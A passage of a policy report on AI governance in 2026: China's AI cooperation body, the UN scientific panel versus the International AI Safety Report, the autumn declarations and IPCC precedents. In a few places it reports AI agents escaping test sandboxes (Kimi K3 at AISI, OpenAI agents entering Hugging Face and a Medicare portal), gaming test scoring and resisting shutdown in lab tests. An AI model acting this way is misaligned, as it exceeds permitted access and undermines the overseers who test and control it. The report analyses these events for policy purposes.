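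### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Qing does praise another international project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a conference there a year later. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow the gap with richer ones. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls it an authoritative and open platform.

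Participants in the Brookings dialogue were less impressed, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They said the launch offered more "optics" than clear commitments, and thought Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing open models.

The organisation's stated purpose is cooperation and development rather than reviewing research, so it does not compete directly with the Report. A closer parallel is a planned series of annual reports on frontier AI safety from the World Internet Conference (2026), a China-based organisation that intended to release the first findings at its 2026 summit in Wuzhen. China is building its own assessments partly with people who also know the Report well. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Report's panel, is listed first among the contributors to the conference's earlier safety study, *Advancing a Global Framework for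 AI Safety and Governance*, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who criticised the Paris summit, is listed second.

### Why back a report and not cite it?

China joined the Report in 2023, when the United States was also taking part, so the later American departure can at most help explain why China stayed. Staying requires little more than a professor's time, and the departure could have made it more attractive as diplomacy. But Chinese officials have promoted their own organisation rather than their support for the Report, so they were probably not seeking credit for staying.

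Domestic priorities better explain the wording of the Chinese texts. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings that followed. It covers nearly thirty risks, but China's binding AI rules have focused above all on politically sensitive content. Singer knows both sides of the comparison well because he was a lead writer of the California report and later helped write the Report's 2026 edition.

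Chinese officials have still raised concerns about the risks. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, in which they listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to improve their ability to block improper behaviour. In July, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international agreement on AI, has an interest in finding such signals, but the speech is on the public record.

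Rivalry with the United States accompanies this concern. Zhong blames the Hugging Face incident partly on lax American policy, and in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models threatened China's critical infrastructure. Chinese models can cause similar trouble. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

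Qing's proposals are also much milder than the warning about human survival. The essay calls for keeping AI under human control but recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. In 2025, Sheehan and Singer found that China gave development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. At the Brookings dialogue, some participants thought that Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought that new frontier models and recent American actions had already begun to change their minds. The *Qiushi* essay is evidence for the second view, though a law with binding duties for frontier developers would be much better evidence.

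## The United Nations: governments set up a second scientific panel

Unlike China's World AI Cooperation Organization, the UN Panel could be a rival to the Report. Its 40 members review AI research for governments and recommend no policies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, also co-chairs the UN Panel. The Paris statement had already mentioned the UN Panel but not the Report. By July 2026 the UN Panel had produced its first report, and governments had met in Geneva to discuss it.

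### How the UN Panel came about

The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology adopted in September 2024, committed governments to creating the panel. An advisory body set up by the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had recommended the panel. The Report's interim version had come out four months before the Compact, so the governments that backed the Report were agreeing to a second review of much the same research.

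Governments then argued over how much say they should have in the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under a June 2025 draft resolution (United Nations, 2025), Guterres was to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states. The July draft dropped those words from the paragraph on selection, and the final text restored them.

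The General Assembly adopted that text, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a summary of the meeting, shows that the American delegate requested a vote that same morning on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United States could also have requested a vote on resolution 79/325, but evidently did not object to the UN Panel strongly enough at that point to do so.

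### The vote on the members

Guterres proposed 40 members on 4 February 2026. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, he said they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO. This time the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

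The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American delegate's objection. She called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quotes her as adding that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Two of the panel's 40 members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American.

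The vote came in the same month that the Report's 2026 edition appeared without the United States' name on it. The UN Panel had not yet met, so the administration cannot have been objecting to its findings. This suggests that the administration was averse to multinational projects in both cases. The panel has no power to regulate, but a government that fears global regulation still has more reason to object to it than to the Report, because the panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and reports to a forum where governments discuss policy.

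Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI. The British delegate urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

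### How the two projects compare

| | The Report | The UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Support from the countries at Bletchley in 2023; the UK commissioned it | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Writers | More than 100 experts under Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Who settles the text | Bengio, after comments from government nominees | The members, by broad consensus |
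| Scope | Risks from general-purpose AI, in 2026 mainly those at the frontier | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
| Known funders | Mostly the UK | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder |
| Secretariat | AISI, with a smaller team at Mila | The UN's digital office |
| Main audience | Policymakers, especially in the countries that back it | All 193 UN member states |

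A diplomat drafting a UN text can cite either document, but all the governments in the room created the UN Panel, whereas the Report belongs to a smaller group. The UN Panel's members come from 37 countries. Eight are African, and the list also includes Russia and Iran, whose governments did not take part at Bletchley. The members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments.

The UN Panel's members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, under a rule that one come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio's election is some evidence that he is trusted beyond the British government, which had chosen him to lead the Report. Balaraman Ravindran, who defended the New Delhi summit's approach to safety, is also a member of the Panel. The UN, in turn, has a nominee among Bengio's advisers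 on the Report.

Neither project recommends policies. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of a press conference on 1 July, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide evidence, because people distort facts when they mix them with preferences. He gave the example of political wrangling over summaries of climate science. Governments are responsible for proposing policy in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the same resolution created. Ressa thought this restraint made the document usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

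Hours after the United States lifted its hold on two Anthropic models, a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that this was not the panel's role.

The panel does not always follow its own rule. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between governments, scientists and frontier developers. Both recommendations are mild, but the second would give the UN a larger role.

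### The preliminary findings

The UN Panel published this document on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. It covers seven areas, including the technology itself, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel intends to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

The members describe progress in AI capabilities as rapid and possibly accelerating. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Computing power is highly concentrated. The United States has 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%.

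The UN Panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nothing in current science can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Both editions of the Report explain at some length how much experts disagree about whether loss of control will happen. The UN Panel says much less about that disagreement, although its mandate includes documenting disagreements.

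Other findings are about people who use AI or live with its effects, and many are more conditional:

- In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced this harm.
- American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages.
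- Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".
- In 11 countries of the global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

The panel also says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about whether productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to growth across an economy, how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or how well most governance measures work.

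The assessment was done quickly, and this shows in places. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60% for the United States alone, compared with 1940. Someone who read only the summary would mistake an American finding for a global one. The assessment is still a useful overview, but there was less time to check it than to check either full edition of the Report.

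### What the UN Panel says about the Report

The UN Panel cites the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's other project, at least eight times. The Panel's references list the 2026 edition twice, under two different numbers, and the first Key Update once. The Panel cites the Report for claims about recent progress, companies' control over safety testing, how hard it is to prevent misuse of open models, and possible help from AI with biological threats.

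They also credit the Report for the evidence dilemma, which the UN Panel's press release had repeated without attribution. Both the press release and the governance chapter leave out the Report's warning about acting too early. Ressa came closer to the original at the press conference, when she said policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without any.

These citations are better evidence of influence than similarities between the two documents would be. But they may partly reflect that the co-chair of one panel led the other, and that scientists usually cite the main reviews in their field.

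The members are less generous in the passage on what makes the UN Panel unique. They call existing assessments valuable but "limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity", without naming any. The first two limits fit the Report fairly well, because 29 countries back it and it concentrates on risk. The third does not fit, because the Report had come out regularly since 2024, while the UN Panel had published one preliminary assessment.

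UN officials have promoted their own panel. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that putting science at the centre of cooperation on AI "starts with" the UN Panel, according to Common Dreams (2026), an American news site. The Report's 2026 edition was already out by then, but the UN Panel had not yet met. At the July launch, he called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He also said that the world could no longer say it did not know, although governments that had backed the Report already had little basis for saying so.

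### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states were invited, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

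The ranking does not mean that governments dismiss the risks. Most of the 193 UN member states have no leading AI developer to regulate, and many lack the staff to assess a model made elsewhere. The UN Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Capacity-building and safety also overlap, since a country needs trained people and computing power to test a model for dangerous behaviour. But the ranking helps explain why many governments might prefer the UN Panel's broad assessment to a report about frontier risks.

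The American delegation took part at working level, five months after the United States had voted against the UN Panel's members. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. These accounts are summaries by Tanner and colleagues and may omit the speakers' qualifications.

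At the Brookings discussion later that month, several participants were fairly hopeful about Geneva. Some saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. They also said that the UN Panel's report had extended the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security. If so, the panel brought some of the Report's main concerns into a forum whose governments had other priorities. Others found the talks abstract and were unsure where they would lead. The forum has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

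### Has the UN Panel shown that it is independent?

Two days after the launch of the Geneva dialogue, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the UN Panel's central claim about itself, that it is independent. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel's value comes from its independence, but that its first report leaves unclear how the members understand, secure and demonstrate that independence.

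The closest thing to a reply is a page in the preliminary report. As UN experts on mission, the members have each promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN employs the staff who helped with drafting, but they answer to the panel on content. The panel also names its donors. These measures protect against direct orders but do little to answer the criticism, which is also about whether outsiders can check the panel's independence. The members describe more than 60 online meetings but do not explain how they settled disagreements, which is one of the things the British delegate had asked them to publish.

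The panel's members write that an unnamed health assistant assessed patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a foreign product. Their source is a trade magazine article about a system from Sber, a Russian state-controlled bank. There is no evidence that the Russian member suggested the passage. But Ukraine had already raised a possible conflict of interest over links to a state-owned bank, and the report does not include members' declarations of interests, which would help readers judge whether there was one.

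Similar questions could be asked about the Report, since its funding and secretariat are British. But it has a clearer procedure for disagreements than the UN Panel, which states only that its members broadly agree and need not endorse every point.

Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, instead calls the UN Panel redundant because UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency already cover its subject. That criticism is weaker, because neither agency has a General Assembly mandate for regular scientific assessments of AI as a whole, and the Panel's closest overlap is with the Report.

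### Successor or competitor

So far the UN Panel has brought the Report's arguments about the evidence dilemma, unreliable safety tests and the lack of dependable methods of control to every UN member state under the UN's name. Governments that want to cite scientific advice on AI can now cite the Panel instead of a project run largely from London. Fewer references to the Report after July 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that governments had stopped listening to its findings.

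The Report and the UN Panel show little sign of competing for money. The UK, the Report's main funder, is not among the Panel's listed donors, and none of those donors is known to have moved funds from one project to the other. But the two compete for Bengio's time and for the attention of officials, who may not read two reviews of the same field in one year.

The UN could also take over the Report's secretariat, which the UK is providing only until countries agree on a long-term home. But taking over the Report is not among the UN Panel's listed next steps, which include short papers on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. The Panel's members serve only until February 2029, so it is not clearly a more permanent home.

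A merger would also change what the Report can include. Ressa described the UN Panel's findings as the minimum on which all 40 members agree, and the most contested findings needed the most negotiation. The Report has more room for minority views, which suits a subject like loss of control. The UN Panel must also avoid military matters, so it considers some risks from chemical and biological weapons outside its mandate. The Report's 2026 edition discusses cyberattacks by state-associated groups, and it is unclear how far a UN version could do the same.

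## The declarations of autumn 2026: whether science or incidents brought safety back

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 names no risk from AI. Seven months later, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models. Two more appeals followed in November, one from Paris and one from the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres. A British parliamentary committee, Communist Party writers in China and the sponsors of several bills in Congress also took up the subject that autumn.

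The UN Panel had published its first findings before the declarations, but by then AI agents had also broken into the systems of real organisations, and safety staff were resigning publicly from AI companies. The incidents explain the timing of the declarations much better than the science does. It is harder to establish whether the Report helped governments understand what had happened.

### The September call

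Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the first of these appeals, according to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), came out on 21 September with signatures from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, the Dutch government's copy listed 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

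The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

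The request for mandatory testing is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. The leaders ask companies to include testing in their own protocols, but do not promise laws requiring it. The request also adds little in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to test them.

Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, so the governments with the most direct power over frontier AI were not among the signatories.

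The leaders give their evidence in two sentences. In the first, they write that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In the second, they mention warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They do not name the Report, the UN Panel, any government's test results or any particular incident, but the first sentence fairly describes that summer's events. The "scientists and executives" could be Bengio or dozens of other people.

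### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron brought together around 50 participants, in Paris and online, including heads of government, leaders of AI companies and researchers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK.

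Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed, but Google and Meta did not. The United States, China and India again did not sign. Neither did Germany, Spain or the European Commission, which had all signed in September. This was a much smaller meeting, though, so they did not necessarily refuse.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The signatories also promise that governments and companies will share warnings about serious incidents, and that governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use.

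*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks teeth. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no deadlines and requires developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories do promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but that may mean little in a country such as the UK, which has no frontier AI law.

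The signatories give hardly any evidence for their concern. They credit "policymakers, researchers, and AI companies" with laying the groundwork, and list five examples: the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments made in Seoul, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a Security Council meeting and the September call. None of these is a scientific assessment. They also mention an international network that works on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, but cite none of its results.

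Bengio is on the Canadian list as a signatory for LawZero, his AI safety non-profit, so ignorance of the Report cannot explain why the declarations leave it out. He may have had little say over the wording, though.

The Call does not mention the summer's incidents either, although its signatories include OpenAI and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. A text that needed OpenAI's signature was unlikely to draw attention to the break-in, so the omission is weak evidence that the incident did not matter to the governments involved.

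### Guterres's appeal

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres closed a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (AFP in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

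The summit's own call to action put more weight on capacity. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. This is an official's account of that call's influence on the summit's text, but Ranne's government had launched the call.

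On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that the UN Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He was the only one of the three to name a scientific assessment, and he chose the UN's own. Since the UN Panel cites the Report repeatedly, some of the Report's findings reached the Council indirectly. But Guterres had promoted the panel long before the summer, and in September he had instead cited people on the front lines of the technology, saying that the world could not ignore their concerns (the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

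| Appeal | Scientific assessment | Government testing | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | None named | A request for shared standards and trusted evaluation, but no results | Recent cases, without names |
| Paris Call | None named | An international evaluation network, but no results | None; only a plan to share future reports |
| Guterres, 23–24 November | The UN Panel | A request for common methods, but no results in news reports | Serious incidents and near misses in general |

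### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The Report's 2026 edition comes out |
| Later in February | Ninety countries endorse the New Delhi Declaration |
| 12 June | The US government cuts foreigners off from two Anthropic models |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet at Evian |
| 1 July | The UN Panel publishes its preliminary report |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
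| September | The Australian government learns of a breach of a Medicare data portal; a researcher resigns publicly from Anthropic |
| 21 September | Leaders publish the call for control of frontier AI |
| By early October | The leader of OpenAI's safety reports has resigned |
| 9 November | Nine governments and several AI companies back the Paris Call |
| 23 November | Guterres asks for a global framework within a year |

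The break-in at Hugging Face mattered because the agents were supposed to be inside an isolated cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The Medicare breach involved a government system. The Australian magazine *Information Age* reported that an OpenAI agent had entered the portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

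The resignations added testimony from people who had seen the companies' work. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken". Robinson's departure became known too late to have influenced the September call, but it may have influenced the Paris Call, which added a promise to whistleblowers. The idea predates the departure, however, since California had protected whistleblowers by law a year earlier.

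### Did the incidents do it alone?

The argument that incidents brought safety back starts with the New Delhi declaration. Governments had had the 2026 edition of the report for about two weeks when they endorsed the declaration, which mentioned no risks. If a new scientific review were enough to bring safety back, the effect should have been visible by the spring. Instead, the September call came about two months after the break-in, and the first evidence it cited was a description of such events.

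The record of the countries that started the call also supports this explanation. Norway and Finland are not among the 29 countries that back the 2026 edition, although the EU, to which Finland belongs, has its own nominee. Only ten of the 20 countries on the first list back the Report. India, whose minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. Supporting the Report was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to sign.

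Governments that backed the Report were far more likely to sign than others. Counting both published lists, 13 of the 29 backers signed at least one text, compared with 11 of the other 164 UN members. This does not prove that the Report caused the difference, because governments with AI experts and an interest in safety are more likely both to nominate a panel member and to sign a declaration about frontier models.

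The timing does not fully support the incidents explanation either, because some governments were returning to safety before the summer's best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. At Evian in June, G7 leaders promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They asked officials and cybersecurity experts to assess what frontier models could do to financial stability and jobs. The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026) went to parliament on 3 July, too early to be a response to the break-in.

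This is weaker evidence of the Report's influence than it might seem. The Evian summit opened three days after Washington's order on Anthropic's models, and the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American systems. They had just seen that the newest models were powerful enough for the US government to withhold, which is a separate cause from both a rogue agent and the Report's review of the literature.

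Company executives were another influence. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that by mid-September AI companies were increasingly calling for slower development. But according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX wanted a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Even so, a prime minister may pay more attention to developers who worry about their own products than to a report of several hundred pages.

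A popular statistic on how many world leaders raise concerns about AI doesn't help us choose between these causes. UN News, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), counts 135 leaders who did so at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. So much happened in AI during those nine years that we can learn little from the rise about what changed in 2026.

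### Or had the Report prepared officials?

The alternative explanation is that officials could react within two months because they had already learned about this kind of problem from the Report. This has some merit. An adviser who had read the 2026 edition's findings on how models exploit loopholes in tests could have recognised the break-in as a serious case of a known problem rather than a strange accident at one company.

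The wording of the Paris Call is compatible with this. The signatories describe loss of control as a risk, but refer to "AI control incidents" when they discuss reporting. This fits the Report's strict definition, which does not count an escape as loss of control if the developer can still end it. But the wording is weak evidence, because the companies may have wanted the milder phrase, and governments could have taken the term "loss of control" from the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission had published 16 months earlier.

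UK officials could learn about the models from AISI's own tests. Countries without such an institute needed an outside review more, so if the Report prepared anyone, its effect should be easiest to find in places like Norway or Kenya.

Three kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Drafting records.** A briefing note from July or August that explained the break-in with the Report's findings would support preparation. Notes based only on news stories, METR's investigation and calls with companies would support the incidents.
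- **Officials' accounts.** The people who drafted the September call could say what they had read before the summer, and whether it changed their advice.
- **Earlier citations.** A reference to the Report in a national strategy from before July would be worth more than one in November, because by then anyone looking for support could have found it.

The public record contains little evidence that the Report prepared the ground for the declarations. No known draft or statement by an official credits it with either one. Differences between versions of the Paris Call show that its text was not quite settled on the day. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification, but this change has no obvious connection with the Report. The Report may still have helped, since preparation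 of this kind would leave few traces in a short diplomatic text, but on present evidence the incidents are the better-supported explanation for safety's return.

### France in February 2025 and November 2026

France's two Paris meetings can be compared because they took place under the same president. At the summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion in private investment for AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, found that even discussion of current harms was muted there, let alone discussion of future ones. In November 2026, Macron warned of "real risks" to security and set out three priorities: independent public assessment of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

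The change had begun in France some weeks before. On 14 October, Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI, according to Loupia (2026) in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. But Loupia adds that security duties for companies still depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had not debated, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

The Paris Call kept some French priorities. It presents safety as a foundation for adopting AI and defends the benefits of open-weight models, while acknowledging that users can remove their safeguards. Unlike the 2025 statement, which 58 states signed, it names the most serious risks, but far fewer governments supported it.

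France backed both editions of the Report, so its support alone cannot explain why the government changed its language. The signatories left out both the Report and the risks it describes in 2025, and when they included the risks in 2026, they still did not mention the Report. The Report's absence from an official statement is therefore a poor guide to how seriously a government takes the risks.

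The Paris Call's list of earlier work also leaves out the 2025 Paris summit, but it includes the Seoul commitments. France had dropped the review of those commitments from the 2025 summit's programme.

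## Climate assessments under unsympathetic governments: a longer record for comparison

Governments have had the Report for less than three years, which is too short a time to show how such an assessment fares as administrations change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has existed since 1988. Governments have requested, negotiated and disputed its findings, and the United States has withdrawn from it. The IPCC's record suggests that findings can stay in use after a powerful government rejects them, mainly in courts, states and countries that government does not control.

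### How governments approve an IPCC summary

As De Pryck and Hulme (2022) explain in *Governmental Approval*, governments take part in an IPCC assessment from the start. They decide whether to commission a report, then agree on its outline. Scientists then write the chapters, and governments comment on drafts. Finally, delegates meet the authors for about a week to go through the summary for policymakers line by line.

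The IPCC's procedures (2013) distinguish three levels of endorsement. Delegates "approve" the summary after discussing every line. They "adopt" the longer synthesis report section by section. They "accept" the full chapters without discussing each line, which means only that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover of a full report must therefore include the words "but not approved in detail".

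When delegates object to a sentence in the summary, the authors suggest wording that still fits the chapters. If that fails, the delegates can record their disagreement in a footnote, but few countries want to be named there, and most prefer to have it recorded in the minutes. Sometimes the delegates agree to delete the sentence. The authors also have some power. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write a 2014 report, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

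The special report on global warming of 1.5°C, which delegates approved in South Korea in October 2018, shows that the approval process can restore content as well as weaken it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) records that Saudi Arabia opposed any mention of "nationally determined contributions", the official name for countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. The delegates removed the name but kept the finding that the pledges would not limit warming to 1.5°C. They also deleted a statement that investment in fossil fuel extraction and conversion would fall by about 25% over two decades. However, France and Belgium won back a description of coal use that an earlier draft had dropped.

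### What each design gains and loses

The IPCC's approach makes a summary harder to dismiss. De Pryck and Hulme write that governments are generally expected not to question an approved statement in other international negotiations. But an unsympathetic government can press for changes to the text before it is approved. In the IPCC's early years, Saudi Arabia and the United States repeatedly tried to shift attention to the remaining uncertainties. In 2013, according to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on total emissions, which was the last part of that summary to be approved. After delegates fought in 2014 over a graph of emissions by countries' income, some authors complained of a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them.

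Bengio has the final say on the Report, so governments cannot delete sentences from it, but they have not agreed to its text either.

| What a hostile government can do | With an IPCC summary | With the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken a finding | Bargain over each line | Comment on drafts; the chair decides |
| Record an objection | Use a footnote or the minutes | Use a footnote or an appendix |
| Deny that it agreed | Awkward, because its delegates approved the text | Easy, because it never had to agree |
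| Leave | Loses its say over future wording | Loses only the chance to comment |

Politicians may not know what their own country's delegates have approved. According to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, British parliamentarians tend to think the world has longer to stop emissions rising than the IPCC found.

### The fight over "welcome"

In December 2018, two months after the meeting in South Korea, the countries in the UN climate treaty (UNFCCC) met in Katowice, Poland, where they had to respond to the 1.5°C report they had requested three years earlier. The Maldives, speaking for small island states, wanted the conference to "welcome" the report, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018). The EU, the least developed countries and many others agreed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed the word, and the United States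 said that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not mean the US endorsed it. Someone suggested welcoming "the effort of the IPCC experts" instead, but many delegations thought this was too little.

A State Department spokesman quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* said that the United States would note the report and thank the scientists, but that welcoming it would "denote endorsement". American delegates had prepared this position in South Korea, where, as Bose (2018) reports in *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted*, they argued that accepting the chapters did not mean endorsing them, since nobody had negotiated the chapters line by line. This is a fair reading of the IPCC's rules. They then made the same argument about the summary, where it is much weaker because they had negotiated that text line by line. According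 to Eco-Business, the Saudi negotiator, Ayman Shasly, gave a scientific reason, citing gaps in the research.

The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019) contains the final decision, in which the countries welcome the assessment's "timely completion", thank the scientists and invite one another to use the findings. Camilla Born of the think tank E3G told CNN, in *COP24 climate conference*, that the compromise recognised the assessment without judging its value. However, the countries did judge its value when they described it as "reflecting the best available science".

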